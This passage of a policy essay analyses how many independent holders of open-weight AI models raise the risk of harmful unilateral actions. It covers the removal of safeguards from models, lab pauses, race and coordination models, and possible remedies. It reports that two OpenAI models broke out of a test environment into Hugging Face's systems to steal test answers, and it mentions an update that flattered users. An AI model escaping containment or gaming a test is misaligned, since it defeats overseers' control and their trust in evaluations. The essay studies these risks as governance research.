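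Some survey questions come closer to measuring tolerance for risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In *Thousands of AI Authors*, 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed. But these answers still depend on how much danger people see as well as how much they would tolerate, because a person who sees little danger has little reason to want a delay. A survey could isolate tolerance by stating the probability of harm and asking whether the respondent would go ahead.

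Better evidence can bring people's risk estimates closer together, but it does little to reduce differences in how much risk they will tolerate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, so some of the disagreement might shrink if they learned more. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher risk estimates. Learning about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it.

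### Thousands of models without safeguards

Holders' public actions are easier to measure than their opinions. The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original modifications and another 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers.

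At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% had published only one. The copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but further copies survive elsewhere. A single producer modified models from 72 families in 79 days, overriding each developer's decision that its model should refuse certain requests.

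More people removed safeguards from models after doing so became easier. It was already cheap, but it took some knowledge of how models work internally until late 2025, when somebody published a tool that automated it. Average output rose from about 89 original modifications a month to about 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 in four and a half months. New models came out in the same period, so the tool may not explain the whole increase, but 54% of new originals in early 2026 were made with it.

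These numbers are approximate because a language model sorted the search results, nobody checked a sample by hand, and the search missed private copies and other sites. 10a Labs cites two earlier studies that found about 8,600 and 11,000 such models. The models in the first study still refused about a quarter of unsafe requests, so the removal often works only partly.

The total also overstates how many decisions changed anything. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, have had their safeguards removed, but only the producer of the first working version changed the outcome.

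It is unclear whether the producers meant well. Some people find refusals patronising, and others want a model for writing fiction or testing the security of their own systems. Private gain may also be a motive, since a commercial AI service paid a hobbyist to make one of the models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend such models. It classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots.

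Most producers of the modified models probably believe that their models do more good than harm, or at least no harm. If so, removing safeguards is the closest thing on record to the well-meaning error described in the original model of the unilateralist's curse. However, it is hard to show that removing them from the weaker models was an error. About 41% of the modified models have between three and eight billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.

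### Crime with open models

Some holders mean harm. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The people who make these images are not acting on a mistaken view of the common good, so a more accurate estimate of the harm would not stop them.

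Cyberattacks provide more recent evidence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using software intended for authorised security tests, which lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The agency says attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones. It does not give the share of attacks that use each, so nobody can say how much of the rise is due to open weights.

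The agency also says that the agents exploit no new kinds of weakness and give a typical attacker no new capability, but they work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. For now, they are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks that the agency has seen.

These crimes are serious, but they differ from the curse in how the damage adds up as well as in motive. Each attack hits a particular organisation, and others can learn from it and repair the same weakness. The total damage grows in proportion to the number of holders who each attack a company, but once one holder has published a dangerous discovery, others who publish it add little further damage. The crime figures do confirm that some holders will do things most people would refuse to do. In the model, even a very small reckless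 minority is enough to make a step nearly certain if its members are able to take it.

### Research loops at home

Individuals have also started to run automated AI research, usually with innocent motives. Early in 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a program of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on a single graphics chip. A person writes instructions in plain English. An AI agent then edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks how well it predicts text it has not seen, keeps the changes that help, and starts again. In his announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, Karpathy describes the goal as the fastest possible progress "without any of your own involvement".

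Nekkalapu (2026), in *I Let Karpathy's AutoResearch Agent Run Overnight!*, says that 60,000 GitHub users starred the project within a week, though starring a project only bookmarks it and doesn't show that anyone ran it. Nekkalapu ran the agent overnight and found that it had completed more than 40 experiments and made some surprisingly creative changes to the model's design. Forty runs of five minutes each take three hours and twenty minutes of computing, which costs about $13 at a rental price of $4 an hour, plus the cost of the agent.

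Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, adapted the idea to file compression to learn how to give agents larger tasks in "a mostly unsupervised way". Smith gave the agent one number to improve and some constraints that every solution had to meet. The agent was Claude, a closed model, so Anthropic could in principle have stopped the project, but no developer could have done so if the same loop had used an open model.

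Owners oversee these projects mainly through choices they make beforehand, such as the instructions, the score and the length of each run. Nobody has to approve the experiments or watch them. This is reasonable for a small language model or a compression program, because the worst likely result is a wasted night. It would be less reasonable with a more capable model and a larger budget, and the owner can change any of the limits by editing a file.

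Karpathy wants to go further by having many agents explore different experiments in parallel, so that together they resemble a research community instead of a single doctoral student (Fortune, 2026). He says such a swarm could improve any measure that takes little compute to evaluate, or that has a substitute that does, such as training a smaller network. If volunteers pooled their results this way, a promising method could come from thousands of people who could each run only small experiments.

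ChaosGPT, a failed attempt in 2023 to build a destructive agent, ran on GPT-4, so closed weights did not stop someone from trying. The maker may have meant it as a joke, but it would do harm if the model were capable enough to carry out its instructions.

### Why the lack of a catastrophe proves little

No holder of an open-weight model has caused a worldwide catastrophe. This could be because holders are careful, because the models have been too weak, or because the danger is smaller than many researchers fear. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with all three explanations. Carefulness is the least convincing as a general explanation, since more than a thousand accounts removed safeguards when it was cheap and they were able to do it.

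When there are many actors, a good safety record is also less reassuring than it seems. If n independent runs have all been harmless, a common statistical rule puts the chance of disaster per run below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose holders have completed 10,000 unsupervised research runs without harm (nobody has counted them). The chance of disaster would then probably be below 0.03% per run. But if it were just below that limit and 5,000 holders each started one more run, the chance of at least one disaster would still be about 78%. The rule also assumes that the next runs resemble the earlier ones, and a run with a much more capable model would not.

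The share of holders who hold back is also unknown. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers two million models on Hugging Face, and the models that 10a Labs identified would be about 0.6% of that total. But this is a share of files rather than people, and many of the files have nothing to do with chatbots. If between 10,000 and 1,000,000 people hold open weights, the 1,055 producers are between about 0.1% and 10% of them. An unknown number of other holders have removed safeguards without publishing the result.

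Only some of the remaining holders considered removing the safeguards and decided against it. Others never thought of it or didn't know how, and public records don't show which holders are in which group.

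## Does restraint by the leading laboratories still achieve anything?

Restraint by the leading laboratories still matters because thousands of holders can make decisions about a model only after its developer publishes the weights. Only a handful of companies can decide whether to publish the most capable models, and a single release permanently passes later decisions about a model to its holders. Restraint therefore protects only against models that nobody has released yet, and only while every company able to release a comparable model holds back.

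### One release is enough

Suppose that five developers each have a model good enough for them to take a harmful step worth −3. If one of them publishes the weights without ever considering that step, and 5,000 more holders can then take it, the chance that somebody does rises from 0.7% to 99.9%.

Suppose also that the release would bring benefits worth 2, such as cheaper services and more independent research. A developer who pictures a typical holder will value the release at almost +2, because that holder would hardly ever approve the harmful step. The value falls to about −1 if the developer pictures the least cautious of 5,000 holders instead. If all five naive developers mistakenly picture a typical holder, at least one will almost certainly publish. If they all picture the least cautious holder but still make the usual errors of judgment, there is a 58% chance that at least one will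 publish.

If one of the five developers abstains, the chance of a release falls noticeably, from 58% to 50%. If two abstain, it falls to 40%. By contrast, among 5,000 holders, nearly 4,500 chosen at random would have to abstain to reduce the chance of the harmful step to 50%. But developers face the choice again with each generation of models. If two abstained every time and the other three judged each generation independently, the chance of at least one such release over three generations would be 79%.

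A laboratory that decides not to publish its model's weights also has to stop others from stealing them, since a thief could override that decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, recommends that any developer whose AI can automate research protect it to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute.

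### What three developers held back

OpenAI planned a July 2025 release for its first open-weight language model in five years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests because released weights cannot be taken back. The model, gpt-oss, came out in August. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the best closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which followed two days later.

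Testing before an irreversible step reduces the error in a developer's judgment. If one developer halves its typical error about a release worth −1, its chance of wrongly publishing falls from 15.9% to 2.3%. But if four other developers do no extra testing, the chance that at least one of the five publishes falls only from 58% to 51%. If all five halved their errors, it would fall to 11%. OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss could not keep comparable models from the public, because DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were already available, and it did not stop holders from later removing the model's safeguards.

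Meta had long published its Llama models, but in 2025 it delayed the largest, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. It cited "novel safety concerns", though it also had a commercial reason to sell access instead of giving the weights away. While Meta held Behemoth back, nobody else could modify it. But the older Llama models remained in circulation, with more than 140,000 variants by August 2025, and other developers, such as Moonshot, continued to publish. Meta's retreat seems to have had more effect on which developer publishes the best open weights than on whether anyone publishes them.

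AI Frontiers sees the two companies' decisions as part of a pattern in which developers publish models behind the frontier and keep their best ones closed, and argues that the risks are too speculative to justify this. The pattern does make a release easier to judge, because by the time a developer publishes a model, people have used closed models of similar ability for months and the developers of those models have seen some of the misuse. That experience is less useful for predicting what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

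Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. The model therefore failed twice as many tasks as it would have otherwise, but it kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the earlier model. One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

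Restoring the missing knowledge is harder than training away refusals, but even an attacker who leaves the model unchanged has a far better tool than the previous model. Removing an aptitude for AI research in this way would probably be harder still, because that research is mostly the programming, mathematics and data analysis that customers want.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Closed laboratories have also published rules for their own conduct, and some of these rules depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had no such condition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to "make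 unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, essentially those that can replace the company's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
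| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise would apply in a near-tie with a developer of open weights. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and the competitor could hardly argue that it had contained the risk when anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and it lists protections that it expects to maintain whatever others do, but it has not promised to pause in a near-tie, where it would lose the most by pausing.

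The promises already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, and does not think its newest released model meets the threshold by itself. The appendix with the promises does not define "soon", so it is unclear whether an open model that might follow within four to ten months would release Anthropic from the first promise.

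OpenAI has kept a different kind of exception, writing in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the exception when it appeared. The exception may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

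Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* has a broader condition, under which the company's adoption of its own rules may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators.

Conditions like these can lead every developer to lower its safeguards nearly to the level of the least cautious one. Suppose that five developers want safeguards at levels 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20 on a scale of 100. If the four more careful developers each relax to five points above the least careful, the average falls from 64 to 24. One company then in effect sets the level for everyone, as the nation that wants the most cooling does in Weitzman's model of cooling the planet. This is the worst case because it assumes that all four relax their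 safeguards, whereas OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust.

OpenAI's check on overall risk might not prevent such a decline. Once a dangerous model is freely available, a second company that relaxes its safeguards adds little to the danger, so the check becomes easier to pass as the situation gets worse. A mistake could also start the decline. If four developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a competitor has abandoned its safeguards, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them will. If that company then relaxes its own safeguards, the others have a real reason to do the same. OpenAI's commitment to confirm the change before responding is a sensible protection against such a mistake.

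So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have both been more cautious than their conditions require. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the more capable model, which it had never released. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep up.

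If the same model had been open-weight, Hugging Face could still have repelled the attack, but OpenAI could have deactivated only its own copy.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 1,324 people had signed it by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. They do not ask any company to slow down now. They appeal to a government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

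In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who finds the letter's wording much too mild for a danger to all of humanity. Soares would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agrees with him about the danger but thinks many fewer people would have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it.

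The statement does not mention open weights, so it contains no exemption or special demand for their developers. Employees of Meta and Mistral, which have both published open weights, are among the signatories, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. But 1,095 signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone, according to a first-day count that Mowshowitz also reproduces, and Communicate Online lists no Chinese companies. OpenAI, which also signed an industry letter in favour of open weights, hopes to develop the tools with "the open-source community".

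The tools might cover open-weight developers, depending on how they work. If China took part, a system that detected very large training runs could apply to Moonshot as easily as to Anthropic. It would act before a release, while there are still few developers, but it would not restrain anyone who already has the weights and starts a smaller run.

### What a pause can buy

Many people in the industry think that a laboratory that pauses alone only loses ground. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American laboratories and officials also fear that a pause would let China, whose open-weight models are catching up, take the lead. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models.

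The delay a pause achieves depends on whether open-weight developers can advance without copying the leading laboratories. Suppose open models are four months behind closed ones and normally improve at the same rate, and all the closed laboratories pause for six months. If open-weight developers work independently, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the pause ends, so the pause has not delayed dangerous open models. If they can only copy the leaders, they catch up after four months and then have to wait, so every later capability reaches the holders six months later than it would have without the pause.

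Restraint by the leading laboratories probably still slows developers of open models to some extent. These developers do their own research, but many also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A laboratory that stops selling its newest model denies competitors those answers, even if it keeps using the model for its own research. If it instead stops training but keeps selling its existing models, it slows the frontier, but competitors can still train on those models' answers. Anthropic's pause in releases may therefore delay competitors more than an equally long pause in training would, though it does less to slow automated research inside the company.

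A delay keeps the most capable systems scarce, which leaves dangerous decisions to a handful of companies for longer. If each actor has the same monthly chance of making a dangerous mistake, five actors may take years to make one that 5,000 would make within days. But the delay only postpones the problem unless somebody uses the time. Axios quotes Altman as wanting society to "harden" itself against new capabilities, for example by repairing the software that AI can attack. A six-month delay may also achieve more now than it would have a few years ago. One commentator in Mowshowitz's collection used to think pausing was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers.

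A pause can also make an agreement easier to reach, because it shows competitors that a company will accept a loss. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers share a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that it calls this decision costly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants progress slow enough for safety work to keep up.

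Sceptics suspect a commercial motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from rules that slow its competitors. The pauses since then are better evidence of sincerity than the call, although outsiders can't easily tell how much they reduced revenue or slowed progress.

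### More competitors and smaller leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how competition affects how much care teams take in a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its speed is its capability minus that level. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

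Suppose that everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. That is worth doing if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means that s > Δ / e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ / e. With complete enmity (e = 1) and a lead of Δ = 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the teams mind each other's victory much less (e = 0.4), the leader can choose complete safety with the same lead.

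With more teams, the leader is more likely to have only a small lead. The table applies this rule to teams with complete enmity whose capabilities are spread evenly over a range. In the wider range, differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
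| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 50 | 98% | 92% |

Most holders are not competitors in this sense, because they have no chance of beating Anthropic or OpenAI with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Open weights probably affect the race more by shrinking the lead than by adding competitors. If a release lets the runner-up start from a better model and the leader's advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster under complete enmity rises from 60% to 80%. One developer's release can therefore make the remaining laboratories less careful even if no holder does anything harmful with it.

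Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that, in their model, the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a leader who knows that a rival is close will cut corners. But without this information, nobody can check that a competitor has kept an agreement to slow down. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predicted text over time, partly to help establish a common measure of progress. An agreement would need figures like these, but if there is no agreement, they might encourage competitors to race.

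### When states would stop

In that model, a team with complete enmity regards a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. They model two states that can each pause, which is slower but safe, or race for superintelligence. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, and C measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory is.

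For two equally capable states, their formulas give these conditions, where s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), σ is the uncertainty about the technology and B = (1 − s) / σ:

- A state pauses if its rival does when C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.
- A state pauses even if its rival races when C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | C at which a state pauses if its rival does | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
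|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Above 8.9, each stops whatever the other does. Between these values, both would prefer to stop, but each has to trust the other to do so, and an agreement with inspections could provide that trust. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would presumably put C far above 8.9, so the model makes a moratorium look surprisingly achievable. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will act as though C were small.

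A follower is harder to persuade to pause than a leader. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and the other values are those in the first row, the leader pauses once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower pauses only when C exceeds about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of winning. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower continues, which is the outcome people fear when they say a pause would let developers of open weights take the lead.

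Roussel and colleagues consider only two states because they see computing power and talent as very concentrated, and they expect a moratorium to be harder with more states. One reason is that states may disagree about the danger. Suppose each state independently has an 80% chance of judging the danger serious enough to stop. Two states would both stop 64% of the time, but ten would all stop only 11% of the time. If cheaper training allows eight more states to join the race, it will end only if the least worried of the ten decides to stop.

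## Which remedies can work when the holders are many and unknown to one another?

Thousands of holders can't negotiate with one another the way two states or five laboratories can, because nobody has a list of them and many would rather stay anonymous. That rules out most remedies that require the holders' cooperation. Measures aimed at the companies that holders rely on, such as developers, chip sellers and hosting sites, look more promising, though all have large gaps.

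### Asking holders to act alone less often

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who want to serve the common good should become less likely to act alone (or to block others alone) in a unilateralist situation. The reduction should be large enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. Actors can achieve this by sharing and discussing what they know, correcting their own estimates, or leaving the decision to a group or institution.

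Discussion helps most when people disagree because they know different things. But the participants have to find one another first, and sometimes discussing a step means taking it. For example, a holder who describes a cheaper training method to thousands of strangers to ask whether to publish it has already published it. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after hearing all the facts and arguments.

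Holders can correct their own estimates without communicating. In experiments, however, people hardly adjust for the number of others who could act, and a few holders who don't correct their estimates can undo the restraint of all the rest.

A holder who leaves the decision to others can still believe that the step is wise. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any rule that picks one decision-maker would lift the curse. In their deliberately silly example, the tallest person decides, and the chance of wrongly taking a step worth −1 falls to 15.9%, the same as with a single actor.

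Thousands of strangers can't leave the decision to the tallest among them, because they can't find out who that is. But each could draw a private lot with a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning and act only after winning. Somebody would then take a step worth −1 about 15% of the time. The group would also miss a step worth +1 about 43% of the time, mostly because nobody had won. Nothing would stop a holder who lost from drawing again.

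### Obeying, voting and imagining a vote

Bostrom and colleagues offer three more serious norms. One is to obey existing laws and customs, as long as the curse would disappear if everyone obeyed them. Their example is a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous information, after two published studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. The agreement had no legal force, but it could work because journals are few and scientists want to publish in them. But a holder who has found a new training method does not need a journal and can post it on any website.

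Another norm is to promote a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, and to respect the result. A vote follows the median opinion, so a few wildly optimistic people can't decide the result. But nobody could list all the eligible voters, and one person could register many times.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out the people the action would affect. It also leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the step unwise. People who have paid for the chips for a self-improvement run are hardly neutral voters. If they overestimate its value by one unit on average, most of them will vote for a run worth −0.5.

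The losing side also has to respect the result. As with promises of restraint, a few holders who ignored it could still take the step.

The remaining norm suits anonymous holders best, because it requires no communication. Each holder imagines a vote and acts only if a majority would be in favour. The difficulty is that people tend to think others agree with them. Suppose that a holder whose own error is d guesses that the typical holder values the step at V\* + wd, where w is the share of the error that carries over into the guess. The holder then acts only if d is greater than −V\*/w, and the chance that somebody acts is

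P = 1 − F(−V\*/w)^N.

With w at 0.5, the value at which there is an even chance that at least one of 5,000 holders acts moves from −3.6 to −1.8. The chance that somebody takes a step worth −2 falls from near certainty to 15%, but somebody still takes a step worth −1 almost every time. Reducing that chance to 15% would require a w of 0.25. A regular public poll of holders about particular kinds of step might help, since holders would then know part of what they now have to guess.

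### The moratorium of 1974

Scientists have restrained themselves before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where the participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

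The microbiologists had advantages that holders of open weights lack. They belonged to a profession, worked in known laboratories and published under their own names, so colleagues would probably have noticed a breach. The pause was also short and ended in a joint decision about how to proceed, which made it easy to comply with. Nobody could bring the holders of open weights together or notice which of them ignored a pause, but the developers who publish the weights are few enough to meet and to notice if one of them ignores it.

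### What happens to cooperation as groups grow

Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested whether people can bind themselves to cooperate in groups of four, eight and twelve in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*. In each of 20 rounds, every one of the 308 students received 10 points and could put them into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 2.4 and divided it equally among the group's members, so the group gained from every contribution, but each player gained more by keeping the points.

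Before contributing, players could volunteer for a binding commitment to contribute everything, at a cost of 1 point each. The commitment took effect only if all the volunteers then voted for it. If everyone in the group joined, each would earn 23 points instead of 10.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a binding commitment took effect | 39% | 15% | 11% |
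| Votes in which the whole group had volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Groups with someone who always rejected a nearly complete coalition | 42% | 77% | 90% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

About a fifth of the participants always voted no when most of the group had volunteered but a few had not, probably because they disliked letting others free-ride. One such person was enough to block the agreement, and larger groups were more likely to include one, even though the share of such people was no higher. This is the blocking version of the unilateralist's curse. If one in a thousand holders felt the same way, a group of 5,000 would almost never agree unanimously.

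Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had groups of two to nine play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player gains by defecting. They kept the temptation to defect the same for every group size. Players cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% in groups of nine, and only pairs and trios learned to cooperate over the session. Players could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, which is roughly what holders would know about one another.

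Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about the other players. Suppose that a player plans to cooperate until somebody defects, and believes that each of the others will do the same with probability p. All N − 1 of them will do so with probability p^(N − 1), which shrinks quickly as the group grows. In the version of the game where cheating gains as much as being cheated costs, the plan beats immediate defection if

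p ≥ ((1 − δ) / δ)^(1/(N − 1)),

where δ is the chance that the game continues for another tenth of a second, about 0.9983. With two players, p has to be only 0.2%. With nine it has to be 45%, and the same formula would require 99.87% with 5,000.

Nobody has run such an experiment with thousands of people, and these results don't give a figure for holders. The participants also had a private reason to cheat, whereas well-meaning holders want the same outcome but disagree about how to get it. Some larger groups do cooperate. Martínez-Martínez and Normann mention an experiment by Diederich and colleagues with 1,110 people, in which groups of 40 and 100 contributed more to a common pot than groups of ten did. Detemple and Kosfeld note that groups of 60 to 80 households did best in one field study of collective action, though groups may also grow because they are successful.

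But a common pot still fills when some people give nothing, while the holders' restraint fails as soon as one of them publishes the discovery. The small experiments are therefore probably the better guide to this problem, at least in showing that a single dissenter matters more as the group grows.

### Measures that do not need agreement

Other measures change one of the terms in the model. The table shows how each change would affect the result, starting from 5,000 holders, an initiative worth −3 and errors that follow a bell curve. The sizes of the changes are illustrations, not estimates.

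| Change | Measures that might bring it about | Chance that somebody succeeds | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| Nine in ten holders become unable to act | Staged release, control of large computing | 49% | 1.5 |
| Nine in ten attempts fail | Data filtering, resistance to retraining | 49% | 1.5 |
| Acting costs the holder one unit | Licences, hosting rules, liability | 15% | 0.4 |
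| The harm falls by half | Detection, defences | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

A modest cost looks effective here only because large errors are so rare under a bell curve. With the fat-tailed errors discussed earlier, a cost of one unit would leave the chance that someone acts above 99.9%, while removing nine in ten holders would lower it to 97%.

The measures work much better together. If nine in ten holders were unable to act and the rest faced a penalty of one unit, the chance under a bell curve would fall to 1.6%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly concludes that no current measure guarantees the safety of open weights, but several in combination can meaningfully reduce the risk.

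### Fewer people able to act

In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access to a model, watches what they do with it and gradually widens access. A developer that still controls a model can withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose larger version had over three million downloads a month.

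A developer can also let people run part of a model while keeping the rest on its own servers. This slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how secure the hidden part would be. Encrypted models that need the developer's help to run are practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. All these methods postpone the curse, which returns in full once the developer publishes the complete weights.

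Control of large-scale computing could outlast control of the weights, because even someone with the weights needs chips for a self-improvement run. The evidence from export controls is mixed. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, but also says that smuggling and large-scale distillation partly get around the controls, and that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. The controls have probably slowed those developers but have not kept capable open weights from the public.

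Controls on computing would do little to stop anyone from publishing a discovery. They would also need constant tightening as the cost of a run falls.

### Less that each holder can do

Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering dangerous material out of the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, in one case for less than 1% of the computing used in training. That filter also discarded many harmless documents. Results vary, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had no useful effect. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole technical field from the data, and less well when they try to prevent general tendencies such as toxicity.

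Removing dangerous skills from a model may do little to prevent automated AI research, which relies on even more general skills than the hacking skills Moonshot tried to remove. A model may also be able to use dangerous information that somebody gives it, even if it never saw any in training.

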